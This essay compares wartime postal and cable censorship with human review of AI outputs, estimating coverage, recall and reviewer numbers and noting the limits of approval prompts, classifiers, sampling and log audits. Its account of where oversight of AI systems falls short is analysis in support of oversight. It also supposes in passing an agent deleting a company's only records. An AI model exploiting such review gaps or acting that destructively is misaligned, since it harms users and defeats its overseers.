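# What wartime mail censorship shows about the limits of human review of AI outputs

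## What wartime censors did and what reviewing AI outputs involves

In postal and cable censorship, officials inspect letters and telegrams and can pass, alter, delay or stop them. Governments did this in both world wars, and the biggest services employed thousands of people to read mail. Nearly all of it was harmless. The readers were looking for the few letters that gave away details such as a ship's sailing date or a regiment's position, and the even fewer written by spies.

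People who review the outputs of AI systems do much the same job as wartime mail censors. An output here means anything an AI system produces that a person could review, such as an answer, a piece of code or an action by an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision). There are far more outputs than anyone could read, most of them are fine, and the reviewer has to find the exceptions. The censors left evidence of how many readers such work takes, how much each one can read and what they miss. No published study seems to compare that evidence with the evidence on AI at any length, so the parallels are inferences, and some are closer than others.

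### Four censorship services

President Roosevelt created the US Office of Censorship by executive order on 19 December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Censorship*, it censored communications between the United States and any foreign country, as well as communications between foreign countries if their carriers touched US territory. Its director was Byron Price, a journalist who had risen to the top of the Associated Press. According to the National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*, the order let him censor at "his absolute discretion". Price also oversaw a voluntary code for the American press and radio, but he told McDaniel (1972, *The War on Words*) that compulsory censorship of messages crossing the border made up 99 percent of the work. The office closed in November 1945.

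Britain's Postal and Telegraphic Censorship Department ran from September 1939 to September 1945. It answered first to military intelligence, then to the Ministry of Information, and became a separate department in April 1943 (Irving, 2024, *Censorship*). It covered mail entering or leaving the United Kingdom and mail passing through between other countries. It mostly left letters between British addresses alone, apart from "snap checks" and some wider domestic censorship from 1942.

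In the First World War, the American army in France had its own censorship service, the Base Censor's Office. It opened at the port of St Nazaire in August 1917 with one officer and four enlisted men, and soon moved to Paris. Its last head, Captain B. A. Adams, described the system in a report to his superiors, *Operations of Base Censor's Office* (Adams, 1919). Each small unit censored its own mail, with a platoon commander reading and countersigning his men's letters. The Base Censor's trained staff then intercepted some of the sacks, without warning the unit, and read the letters again to check the first reader's work, which was called re-censoring. The office also gave a first reading to letters in forty-nine foreign languages and to the "Blue Envelopes" in which a soldier could send private letters without showing them to his own officers.

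From 1916, the French army's postal control commissions, which were attached to the armies, read samples of soldiers' letters and reported their findings to headquarters. They could hold a letter back, but commanders mainly wanted them to report on morale.

### Stopping information and gathering it

All four services had two aims but gave them different weight. Price's closing report of November 1945, quoted at length in flyingpenguin's blog post *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*, divided the work into "two separate tasks": depriving the enemy of information, funds and goods, and collecting intelligence for use against him. According to PBS, readers of American soldiers' mail had similar instructions in both wars. They were to look for anything of value to the enemy and for signs that the troops' morale was falling.

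The British rules on what to stop were broad. Irving lists military operations, troop movements, shipping, arms production and the location of industrial sites, whether or not the writer meant harm. Censors could also stop anything that might damage British policy, prestige or morale, a loose category that left much to their judgment. The department also gathered information. It passed on letters to and from people whom the security services already suspected, and from December 1939 it used private correspondence to compile regular reports on public opinion. American examiners, the employees who first opened and read letters, copied passages of interest to other agencies onto forms called submission slips. The surviving slips fill 4,340 rolls of microfilm at the National Archives.

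Stopping leaks and gathering intelligence make very different demands on a censor. He has to find the one letter that contains a sailing date to keep it from reaching an enemy agent in Lisbon, but he can learn whether a division's morale is falling from a sample of a few hundred letters. So a service could be poor at stopping leaks and still be very good at gathering intelligence, with the same staff reading the same mail.

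### One letter through the British system

Suppose a woman in Leeds wrote to her sister in Lisbon in 1942. Irving reconstructs what might have happened next from the staff handbook.

Postal staff first drew a sample from the outgoing mail and sent the rest on unread. Examiners received the sampled letters in bundles of twelve. They checked each address, slit the envelope with a paper knife, looked for hidden writing and read the letter through. A letter with nothing of interest in it counted as harmless correspondence and went back into the post.

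A letter that contained a security risk or useful intelligence went to a Duty Assistant Censor, a more senior reader who decided whether it broke the regulations and, if so, whether cutting out a passage would make it safe. In worse cases, the Duty Assistant Censor could "condemn" the letter, meaning stop it altogether, or send it to the security services. The department told its censors to condemn letters only in serious circumstances. It also worked openly, stamping every letter it handled. If a letter could not go forward, staff returned it to the sender with a slip explaining why.

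The woman's letter could therefore get through in several ways, some easier to detect than others. If the Duty Assistant Censor wrongly passed a letter, at least two people had looked at it and one had thought it suspicious. If the sampling missed it, or the examiner saw nothing suspicious in it, no one more senior knew it existed, and the mistake would go unnoticed unless somebody looked for it.

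Censors reviewed telegrams more strictly than letters. In the United States, cable companies had to submit every message to a censor before sending it, and censors sat in the companies' own operating rooms. A cable censor could pass a message, suppress it, or choose from six other options, such as delaying or paraphrasing it. By contrast, as McDaniel notes, postal censors did not read every letter that entered or left the country. The same organisation therefore reviewed every telegram but left many letters unread.

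### What human review of AI outputs means in late 2026

Human review of AI outputs covers several jobs that differ mainly in when the person looks. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control" from "oversight". Control means operational measures that act before or during an AI system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight is either policy and governance or something that happens afterwards. In this report, "review" is a looser term for any case in which a person inspects an output and judges it.

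The person who approves an agent's action before the agent takes it is closest to the cable censor. A coding agent proposes a command and waits for the user to approve it before running it. This form of review is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions of the company's coding agent on its individual and team plans would no longer ask for approval by default. Instead, a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The user becomes involved again when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review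 the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high, as with changes to production infrastructure.

The person clicking "approve" is usually the user, who has other work to do. In that respect, the user is more like the platoon commander in France than a trained examiner. Adams thought the average regimental officer already had too much to do and often found censoring a disagreeable, time-consuming extra.

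Other reviewers read logs, the records of what a system has already done. They cannot prevent the action, but they may be able to repair the damage, assign responsibility or change the rules for next time. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit procedure can identify what happened, and that people often lack the understanding to spot a given kind of failure. Most wartime examiners had less trouble with this, because an educated reader can follow the surface meaning of a family letter even if it hides something else. A reviewer who is not a specialist may be unable to follow a log of several thousand commands, even when nobody has hidden anything in it.

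Other reviewers grade samples. Human reviewers, some of them working for outside contractors, read "a subset of chats" with Google's Gemini assistant, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). They judge whether the answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Graders usually see a chat after the user has received the answer, so they read to learn how the system behaves, much as the French commissions read letters to learn how a regiment felt. Under the same notice, it is users who should closely supervise Gemini's web browsing and tasks, and interrupt if needed.

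Other reviewers handle flagged cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan content and behaviour for signs of violence or other violations of the company's rules. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, trained staff read it in context. They may dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it for a deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Their work is much like the Duty Assistant Censor's, with software replacing the examiner, although much of what they judge is the user's conduct rather than the model's output.

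### Who asks for it

Companies run some of this review for their own purposes, but governments and international bodies also ask for it. Manheim and Homewood find calls for human oversight or control in the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the AI principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation.

The most specific of these demands is Article 14 of the AI Act. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely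 too much on a machine's recommendations. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of these requirements is binding yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements to these dates. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says one reason for the postponement was that the technical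 standards for high-risk systems were late.

Those standards will have to settle a lot, because Article 14 doesn't specify what share of outputs people must read or what share of the bad ones they must catch. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act treats oversight as effective without evidence and without clearly defining what it requires. They also warn that a person who does nothing but approve decisions the machine has already made may add only the appearance of oversight.

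### Four quantities and one identity

Imagine a censorship office that receives 100,000 letters a day, of which ten are bad. The figures are invented, to keep the sums easy.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are bad | 0.01% |
| Coverage | Share of all items that a person reads | 20% |
| Recall | Share of bad items that a reader catches among those seen | 50% |
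| False alarm rate | Share of harmless items that are wrongly flagged | 1% |

The office draws its sample at random, so its examiners read 20,000 letters and can expect two of the ten bad ones to be among them. They recognise half of the bad letters they see. On an average day they catch one. In general:

**expected catches = bad items × coverage × recall**

or here, 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. Nothing in the formula is specific to letters. Put "outputs" for "letters" and it describes a team that grades chatbot answers.

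Because the office reads only some of the letters, even a perfect reader there would catch only two of the ten. The answer is also an average. If each bad letter independently has a one in ten chance of being both read and recognised, the office catches none on about 35 percent of days (0.9 to the tenth power), so the director can learn very little from a day with no catches.

The false alarm rate does not appear in the identity, but it determines how many letters the next reader has to check. At a rate of 1 percent, about 200 of the 19,998 harmless letters in the sample are flagged. The Duty Assistant Censor therefore receives about 201 letters and has to find the one bad letter among them. If that second reader upholds only four in five correct flags, the office stops 0.8 bad letters a day instead of one.

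This estimate also assumes that letters are picked at random. If the office picked them by suspicion instead, the same pile of 20,000 might include six of the ten bad letters, and the office would expect to catch three instead of one. "Coverage" in the formula would then have to mean the share of *bad* items that somebody reads, which may be far above the share of all items read.

The forms of AI review fall at different points on this scale. Prompting a reviewer before every action nominally gives 100 percent coverage, so its effectiveness depends entirely on recall. A grader who checks a small random sample may read each answer with care, but never sees most of the bad answers.

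The office directly observes only the bad letters it catches. It would expect one catch a day from ten bad letters at the rates above, but also from two bad letters if it read everything with the same recall. The number of catches alone cannot distinguish these two very different situations.

### Why the comparison is worth making

In both tasks, people search a huge, mostly harmless stream of text for rare bad items, and the censors did so for years, with trained staff and written rules. How rare the bad items are depends on what counts as bad. Adams reported that his office had detected relatively few attempts to pass military information to the enemy but many attempts by soldiers to tell their families where they were, usually in an easily detected code. AI outputs probably divide in a similar way, with many wrong or careless answers and very few dangerous ones. A reviewer's record of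 catching the common kind may be weak evidence of how well they would catch the rare kind.

The largest difference is who writes the text. Each letter came from a different person, and catching one spy's letter exposed one spy and perhaps his correspondents. A single AI model writes millions of answers, so a fault in it can recur across all of them. Suppose a fault shows up in one output in 10,000, and reviewers read 50,000 outputs at random with a recall of 50 percent. They will see the fault about five times and recognise it two or three times, which may be enough for the developer to find the cause and fix it, even though nearly all the faulty outputs went unread. Reading a modest share of outputs can therefore help a great deal with faults that recur. It helps much less with a single ruinous action, such as an agent deleting a company's only copy of its records, because the reviewer has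 to catch that one action before it happens, just as a censor had to catch a letter giving a ship's sailing date before it went out.

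## How many readers a stream of messages needs

The imaginary office with 100,000 letters a day read only a fifth of them. To read more, it would have needed more examiners, and the number follows from a short formula:

**readers = items × coverage ÷ items per reader per day**

If an examiner reads 80 letters a day, the office needs 250 examiners at work each day to read 20,000 letters and 1,250 to read all 100,000. If mail arrives every day and each examiner works five days out of seven, the office has to employ 40 percent more examiners than that, plus extra to cover illness. The formula also leaves out the clerks who sort the mail and the senior readers who handle what the examiners flag.

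The figure of 80 comes from *Civil Censorship* (1965), a field manual by the US Departments of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force on censoring civilian communications in occupied territory. Planners were to assume that in an eight-hour shift an examiner could process 80 personal letters or 200 cablegrams, or listen to 25 telephone calls. These rates allow six minutes for a letter and about two and a half for a cablegram. According to the manual, the size of a censorship organisation depends mainly on the volume of communications, the percentage that examiners read and a few practical matters, such as how widely its offices are scattered.

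In six minutes the examiner could easily read a page of family news, but also had to check the envelope for pinholes, shine a small light inside it and tape it shut again.

Eighty a day is a planner's assumption, and it dates from twenty years after the war. The wartime figures are scattered widely around it.

### Staff and volume in the two wars

The last column below is a simple division. Where a source gives a weekly total, the division assumes a six-day week.

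| Service and date | Staff | Items a day | Items per head per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, December 1917 | about 4,200, all grades | 495,000 letters, packets and parcels | 118 |
| Britain, January 1944 | 11,768, all grades | not known | – |
| New York station, July 1942 | about 2,000, all grades | about 400,000 handled | 200 |
| US postal censorship at its peak | over 10,000, all grades | over 1,000,000 passing through | about 100 |
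| US postal censorship, September 1942 | over 10,000, all grades | about 167,000 opened | about 17 |
| US prisoner-of-war mail unit, 1942 | 38 examiners at a time | 870 to 1,900 opened | 23 to 50 |

In 1917, the British department's 4,200 staff, almost three quarters of them women, censored 375,000 letters a day and examined another 120,000 newspaper packets and parcels. These figures come from a report in *The Times*, summarised in *The Post Office & Mail Service in WWI* on the history website A Year of War. *Censors' Secrets*, a September 1919 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, gives similar figures of 375,517 letters a day and 4,080 staff.

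That report also gives the weight of a day's letters as four tons, or about 42 letters to the pound. Under the 1965 manual, clerks weighed incoming letters instead of counting them, and allowed forty to the pound. The British total may also have been estimated by weight, in which case the last three digits of 375,517 mean very little.

The staff of about 4,000 included people who broke ciphers and revealed invisible ink, so the examiners must have averaged more than 118 items each, well above the planners' 80. They may have worked faster than the planners expected, or only glanced at some of the mail. About a third of the letters were commercial, and a routine business letter may take less time to read than a family one.

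### A million letters a day or a million a week

The American figures seem to conflict. McDaniel, citing the Office of Censorship's 1945 official report, writes that more than a million letters a day passed through the postal stations, which needed more than 10,000 employees at the peak. Fiset (2001), in *Return to Sender*, a history of U.S. censorship of interned foreigners' mail, writes that in September 1942 more than 10,000 employees at eighteen stations and substations opened and examined nearly a million pieces a *week*.

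*Gentlemen Do Not Read Each Other's Mail* (2004), an online exhibit of censored envelopes, also puts the Postal Division's staff at more than 10,000 civilians. McDaniel's larger figure of 14,462, from the official report, covers the whole Office of Censorship in February 1943, including the people who dealt with cables, telephone calls and the press.

The two figures for the mail can also both be right, because a letter can pass through a station without anyone opening it. If both are right, the Americans opened about one letter in seven.

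The smaller figure, a million pieces a week, is still hard to reconcile with a staff of 10,000. At 80 letters a day each, about 2,100 examiners could have opened that many in a six-day week, and at 50 a day about 3,300 could have. So either most of the 10,000 did work other than reading, such as sorting mail, checking addresses, testing for secret ink and filing reports, or the staff opened more than a million pieces a week.

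There is some reason to suspect that they opened more. In *Trying & Prying*, a July 1942 article, the journalist William Stringer reported that examiners at the New York station went through about 400,000 pieces a day. That is 2.4 million pieces in a six-day week at one station, two months before the whole country was supposedly opening fewer than a million a week. But Stringer's number can't be a count of careful readings either. The station had 2,000 staff, including clerks. Even if all of them had been examiners working at the planners' pace, they would have read only 160,000 pieces a day, or 40 percent of the total.

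A million a day is therefore best taken as the traffic, and a million a week as a rough and possibly low estimate of what people read. Censorship stamps don't settle the question. Under the 1965 manual, clerks stamped "Passed by Censorship" on mail that nobody had examined, and if wartime stations did the same, a stamped envelope doesn't prove that anyone read the letter. A company that publishes the number of AI outputs its review process "covers" could be counting in much the same way, so readers also need to know how many of those outputs a person opened.

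### What one examiner could read

Staff totals for a whole censorship service include people who weren't examiners. Hansard (1939), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the grades and salaries at the Liverpool censorship office, which then employed some 1,300 people, but not how many worked in each grade. A male examiner earned £208 a year, and a male Deputy Assistant Censor, the next grade up, earned £395. For women the figures were £195 and £320. Every letter that an examiner flagged therefore needed a second opinion from someone paid 1.6 to 1.9 times as much.

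The best evidence on examiners alone comes from the American unit that read the mail of prisoners of war and interned civilians. It opened in Chicago in May 1942. Fiset writes that 141 examiners worked there in its first six months, and that at any one time 38 of them were processing "more than fifty pieces of mail each workday".

The wording leaves it unclear whether the fifty pieces were for each person or for the whole room, but Fiset's other numbers show that they were for each person. The unit wrote one submission slip for every 64 letters it opened and collected intelligence from 2,120 pieces of mail. If each of those pieces produced one slip, the unit opened about 136,000 letters in six months. Thirty-eight people sharing fifty letters a day would have opened fewer than 8,000. Fifty each looks like a good day rather than an average one, because 136,000 letters over six months of six-day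 weeks come to about 870 a day, or 23 for each of the 38 places at the tables.

Those letters were often very short, but they took a long time to examine because many were in foreign languages and the unit was also reading for intelligence. Price wrote in January 1943 that the unit tried to extract every item of information of actual or potential value from each letter and file it in the prisoner's record. An examiner who only has to decide whether a letter mentions a ship can finish much sooner.

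For planning, a range of 25 to 100 letters per examiner per day seems reasonable, with the low end for foreign or difficult mail and the high end for quick checks. This range is a judgment based on limited and partly second-hand figures. It is probably correct to within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for the comparison with AI.

### When the mail outgrew the staff

Mail reaching the American Base Censor's Office in Paris rose from December 1917 until November 1918, as the army in France grew. By the end of August 1918 the office could not cope. Captain Adams wrote in *Operations of Base Censor's Office* that for the next month the physical handling of the mail alone, apart from censoring it adequately, "was a severe task for the entire personnel". The office was also taking on new duties. In late August it sent officers to Liverpool to take over censoring American units'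 mail from the British, and in September it became responsible for the mail of prisoners of war.

Things improved in the second half of October. On 14 November, three days after the war ended, 79 soldiers and two officers arrived from the United States, giving the office enough staff for the first time since June. The 81 arrivals were equal to a third of the 243 people working for the office when Adams wrote his report, which suggests how short-handed it had been.

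By the formula, if the number of items doubles and the staff stays the same, either coverage halves or each reader works twice as fast. The Paris office mostly reduced coverage. It had a rule of forwarding mail within a day, and it neglected re-censoring, its check on the regimental officers. An overloaded review team at an AI company would be tempted to do the same, because its managers would notice a growing queue at once but might never notice that the checks on the reviewers had stopped.

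Some services could grow very fast. Fiset puts the number of American postal censors at 349 on about 19 December 1941, 3,547 by mid-March and more than 10,000 by September. Short training made this possible. According to McDaniel, new censors trained for hardly more than a week before they started opening mail. Most needed only to read English attentively and learn a list of forbidden subjects.

Censors with rarer skills were much harder to find. At the end of 1941 the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which ran the first American internment camps, held 633 Japanese nationals at Fort Missoula in Montana. Few younger Japanese Americans could read Japanese well, and their parents, as enemy aliens, could not take the job. Bundles of Japanese letters had nearly reached the ceiling of a storage room before a censor who could read them arrived on 21 January 1942. A national total of several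 thousand censors did not help the camp, which needed people who could read Japanese. The formula therefore has to be applied separately to each kind of mail, and Fort Missoula needed more than the one Japanese reader it had.

Looking for fewer things did not save much work either. In January 1944 a member of Parliament asked how far the British staff of 11,768 would shrink if they dealt only with information useful to the enemy, sabotage, espionage, economic warfare and currency restrictions. Brendan Bracken, the Minister of Information, answered that this "would make no significant contribution towards a further reduction" (Hansard, 1944). He was defending his department, but his answer is plausible, because an examiner has to read the whole letter whether he is looking for five subjects or twenty. Likewise, a team that reviews AI outputs only for the gravest dangers will need nearly as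 many readers as one that looks for every fault, unless an automated system selects the outputs worth reading.

### Limiting what people may send

If a service can't find more readers, it can reduce the number of items. The American internment camps did this openly. In Fiset's account, the first rules, from January 1942, allowed each detainee two letters a week, at least one of them in English. Detainees could also send four postcards in English, or two in another language. A letter could have twenty-four lines and a postcard seven. These limits were meant to keep outgoing mail from exceeding what the censors could read.

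The rules at Fort Missoula allowed the 633 Japanese detainees to send up to 633 letters a week in Japanese, or about 105 per working day. One examiner could not read that many at the planners' pace, even without postcards or incoming mail, which had no limit on number or length. Letters to lawyers and business associates were also exempt from the limits. When the censors fell behind, the camps temporarily tightened the limits. Fort Missoula's commander once cut Italian-language letters to one a week because his Italian-speaking censor was overworked.

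Later in 1942 the camps began using a printed letter form with exactly twenty-four lines to enforce the limit. Censors could return a letter for having a twenty-fifth line. These restrictions were hard on the detainees, for whom letters were often the only contact with their families.

Academic publishing now has a similar problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, relies on volunteer experts to judge submissions. Its 2027 program committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions, made the submissions public under their authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous conferences had each drawn about 800 submissions. Even with the cap, the public list for 2027 showed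 1,665 in November 2026, about twice as many.

If we assume that each paper needs three reviews and each review takes a working day, the total rises from 2,400 days of expert work to about 5,000. The committee can't fill the gap by hiring people and training them for a week, because people who can check a new proof are about as scarce as readers of Japanese were in Montana. It lets reviewers use AI, which may speed them up. The video seems cleverer than the cap, because it makes each submission harder for an author who doesn't understand the paper while adding very little work for an honest one.

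### Applying the formula to AI

People send chatbots far more messages than the censors ever faced. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's chatbot received about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Most messages get an answer, so that is about 2.6 billion answers a day from one company's product. The figure is more than a year old and almost certainly too low now.

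If a reviewer can judge 200 answers a day, the planners' pace for cablegrams, reading everything would take 13 million reviewers at work every day. That pace is generous for any answer whose facts need checking. At the planners' slower pace for letters, it would take more than 32 million reviewers.

| Coverage | Reviewers at 200 answers a day | Reviewers at 80 answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13,000,000 | 32,500,000 |
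| 1% | 130,000 | 325,000 |
| 0.1% | 13,000 | 32,500 |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 3,250 |

At its largest, the US Office of Censorship had 14,462 employees. If all of them read at the faster pace, they would cover about one answer in 900. How fast examiners actually worked is uncertain, but even at three times that pace, the same staff would miss more than 99.6 percent of the answers.

Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and the formula works with these too. A token is about three quarters of an English word. If an average letter has 250 words, an examiner who reads 80 letters a day reads 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens of output would take about 37 million working days to read. Many published token counts overstate output, however, because they also include the text that models read.

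So far every item has been about as long as a letter. Much of what AI produces in late 2026 is longer and harder to review. The next table keeps the volume at a million items a day and the coverage at 1 percent, and changes only the kind of item. The review times for the code change and the agent log are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the effect.

| Item | Time to review one | Items per reader per day | Readers needed |
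|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 2.4 minutes | 200 | 50 |
| One-page letter | 6 minutes | 80 | 125 |
| Code change | 30 minutes | 16 | 625 |
| Agent log of 3,000 commands | 12 hours | 0.67 | 15,000 |

The estimate of twelve hours per log assumes that each command and its result take up ten words, for a total of 30,000 words per log, and that the reviewer reads 20,000 words a day, like the examiner. A reviewer who doesn't have to open envelopes might read four times as fast, which would reduce the number of people needed to 3,750, still thirty times as many as for letters. The reviewers would also have to understand what the commands do, so an AI company could not recruit them the way the Office of Censorship recruited teachers and housewives in 1942.

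The number of items reviewed is a poor measure of effort when items differ so much in length. A team could double its count by choosing short chats over long logs, which would make its coverage look better even though it had read less of the text in which an agent could do harm.

The choice of item matters just as much when a person has to approve an agent's actions beforehand. If each of the same 3,000 commands is a separate item, one reviewer working at the cable censor's pace would need fifteen working days to approve them all. An agent can issue that many commands in a day, and a user who wanted to keep up over eight hours would have less than ten seconds for each. If the agent stopped for approval at only 100 of the 3,000, the user would have almost five minutes for each decision, about as long as an examiner had for a letter.

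## Choosing what to read by watch list, route and random sample

When a censorship service could read only part of the mail, its censors pulled out particular people's letters, read mail on some routes more closely than on others, and sampled the rest. How well they chose could matter more than how many readers they had.

### Watch lists

A watch list held the names and addresses of people whose mail the censors always wanted to read. Irving writes that from 1940, staff in the British censorship department's Information and Records Branch worked on these lists with the security services and passed the names to the censors. In April 1941 the list held 1,681 names, which the staff sorted using card indexes.

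A card index suits a watch list because a clerk can add or remove one name without retyping the others, and each card has room for instructions. The Senate Select Committee's *Domestic CIA and FBI Mail Opening Programs* (1976) describes a later American programme in which the FBI was to send the CIA a three-by-five card for each person whose mail it wanted watched. The card was to include details to identify the person, how long the name should stay on the list, and whether to open the letters or only photograph the envelopes.

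Checking an envelope is much quicker than reading a letter. If a clerk needs five seconds to compare an envelope with the index, which is probably optimistic for 1,681 names, 17 or 18 clerks can check 100,000 letters in an eight-hour day. Reading them all would take 1,250 examiners.

A watch list finds only people already under suspicion, and a spy can avoid it by using another name. Lists also tend to grow. The CIA's list had ten to twenty names in the mid-1950s and about 600 by the end of the programme, partly because staff kept adding people who were in contact with those already on it. At various times it included the novelist John Steinbeck and the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. According to a 1961 CIA memorandum, a very large percentage of the names came from leads in letters that officers had not selected by name.

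A list of senders is less useful for AI outputs, because the same model may have written all of them. The user, the task and the tools the model can use do vary, and sorting outputs by these is closer to what the censors did with routes.

### Routes

Anyone in an Allied country who wanted to write to the enemy usually had to go through a neutral country, so censors checked mail to and from neutral countries more closely. *Le contrôle télégraphique et postal militaire pendant la Première Guerre mondiale* (Jérôme Bourguignat, 2007) shows a 1916 letter from Mexico to Spain, containing four cheques payable in Germany, that the French postal control commission in Bordeaux seized.

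Neutral countries responded by sending mail on shipping lines that avoided Allied ports, and the Allies then began seizing mail at sea, despite vigorous protests. From 1916 to 1918, the French tightened their controls whenever they found a gap that enemy agents were using. Supposedly diplomatic mail gave them particular trouble. Genuine consular mail was exempt from inspection under certain conditions, and from July 1917 it carried a stamp showing that it had not been inspected.

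Coverage therefore ranged from zero for exempt consular mail to 100 percent for American telegrams. The American internment camps seem to have aimed for 100 percent too, since they limited detainees' letters to the number the censors could read.

Suppose a risky route carries a tenth of the mail but half of the bad letters. Censors will then find nine times as many bad letters per hour on that route as in the rest of the mail. This advantage lasts only until the senders of bad letters find another route, as the neutral shippers did.

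### A sample of French soldiers' letters

*Pour en finir avec le « moral » des combattants* (André Loez, 2010) reports that the French army's postal control commissions read between one in 40 and one in 80 of the soldiers' letters and checked each unit about once a month. The readers, called controllers, had detailed instructions to look for complaints, signs of antimilitarism, confidence in victory and political opinions. They rated each regiment's morale on a five-point scale from "very good" to "bad".

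Loez thinks some historians are badly wrong to compare these samples to opinion polls. Pollsters put a question to people who choose to answer it, whereas the controllers searched private letters for telling passages and based their verdict on the few letters that discussed the war or politics. One controller estimated in October 1916 that nine letters in ten were of no use to him. He found pacifist remarks scattered among one or two hundred insignificant letters, and admitted that he could not tell how widely soldiers shared those views.

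Some writers also held back because they knew the army might read their letters. In June 1917, when mutinies were spreading through the French army, a controller reported on an "incident" in the 109th Infantry Regiment. Out of 1,000 letters, 800 didn't mention it. The other 200 described it, but barely thirty gave an opinion of it, and he thought the rest of the writers kept quiet for fear of the censor. He warned that morale might be worse than the letters suggested.

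That silence leaves the overall approval rate very uncertain. Suppose that 20 of the 30 soldiers who gave an opinion approved of the incident (an invented number). Approval among all 200 could then be anywhere from 10 percent, if none of the 170 silent soldiers approved, to 95 percent, if all of them did. Reading more letters would not narrow this range much, because the missing opinions are not in the letters.

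Loez concludes that historians should give up the idea of soldiers' "morale" altogether. One can accept his criticism of the sample without going that far, because a sample can still measure what the letters contain. If the controller drew his thousand letters at random, between about 17.5 and 22.5 percent of the regiment's letters mentioned the incident, with 95 percent confidence. His round numbers look more like an estimate than a count, so the real margin is probably wider. Such a sample can also reveal change. If twice as many letters contain complaints in July as in June, something has probably happened in the regiment, unless the soldiers have become less afraid of the censor.

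### What Cold War mail opening found

The best figures for comparing methods of selection come from peacetime. Between 1940 and 1973 the CIA and the FBI secretly and illegally opened mail inside the United States, mostly to find Soviet and other communist spies. In the mid-1970s, a Senate select committee chaired by Frank Church (the Church Committee) and a presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller examined these programmes. The commission covered them in a chapter called *The CIA's Mail Intercepts*.

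Wartime letter writers knew about the censor, while Americans in the 1950s had good reason to think their mail was private. The CIA assumed that foreign spies also relied on that privacy. Reading the same number of letters may therefore have uncovered more in peacetime than it would have under open censorship.

The CIA's largest programme, in New York, had access to 28.3 million letters to and from the Soviet Union over twenty years. Its officers photographed the outside of 2.7 million and opened 215,820, or about one in 131. The Rockefeller Commission's figures for the last full year show how the pile shrank at each stage:

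| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| Handled | about 4,350,000 |
| Envelope examined | over 2,300,000 |
| Envelope photographed | about 33,000 |
| Opened and read | about 8,700 |
| Opened because of the watch list | about 5,000 |

The CIA estimated that the watch list accounted for a quarter of the letters opened over the life of the programme. The other three quarters, some 160,000 letters, were not selected at random, although the CIA said they were. One officer told the Church Committee that he had no instructions on what to open apart from memorising the watch list. He followed his "individual taste" and liked Central and South American letters that the Post Office had misrouted. Nobody knows what chance each letter had of being picked, so the 160,000 letters can't be used to estimate what was in the rest of the mail.

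The FBI ran smaller programmes and chose its letters more carefully. In 1959 it questioned a captured spy, who explained how he and others had been told to address letters to their superiors abroad. The FBI gave the name "indicators" to the envelope features that could therefore suggest a spy had sent a letter. It based two programmes on them, Survey No. 1 for outgoing mail and Survey No. 2 for incoming mail. For Survey No. 4, in Miami, it used lists of false names and cover addresses that spies were known to write to.

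| Programme | How officers chose letters | Letters opened | Spies identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, New York, 1953–73 | Watch list and personal taste | 215,820 | 0 |
| FBI Survey No. 1, New York, 1959–66 | Indicators and known addresses, outgoing mail | 1,011 | 3 (including any found in Washington) |
| FBI Survey No. 2, New York, 1961–62 | Indicators, incoming mail | about 2,350 | 0 |
| FBI Survey No. 4, Miami, 1963–66 | Known false names and cover addresses | 400 | 2 |

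The CIA opened more than 200 times as many letters as the FBI did in Survey No. 1 but identified no spies. CIA officials disagreed about the value of the other information the programme collected. James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, considered the programme probably the most important overview his staff had of Soviet intelligence activities. Howard Osborn, the CIA's director of security, called the product "worthless". The FBI received copies or summaries of more than 57,000 items and opened new investigations based on some of them, but the agent who handled the paperwork for five years considered 95 percent of the items valueless.

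Survey No. 1 needed only seven agents to look at more than 425,000 envelopes a week. If each worked forty hours, they spent about 2.4 seconds on each envelope, while planners allowed an examiner six minutes for a letter.

In Miami, FBI agents screened 12,000 to 20,000 letters a day for three and a half years. If they worked five days a week, that is very roughly 14 million letters. They opened only 400, and about 60 of those had secret writing in them or on the envelope. If they found every such letter, about one in 230,000 had secret writing, and opening 400 at random would almost certainly have found none. Even if they missed nine out of ten letters with secret writing, the ones they opened were thousands of times more likely than average to have it.

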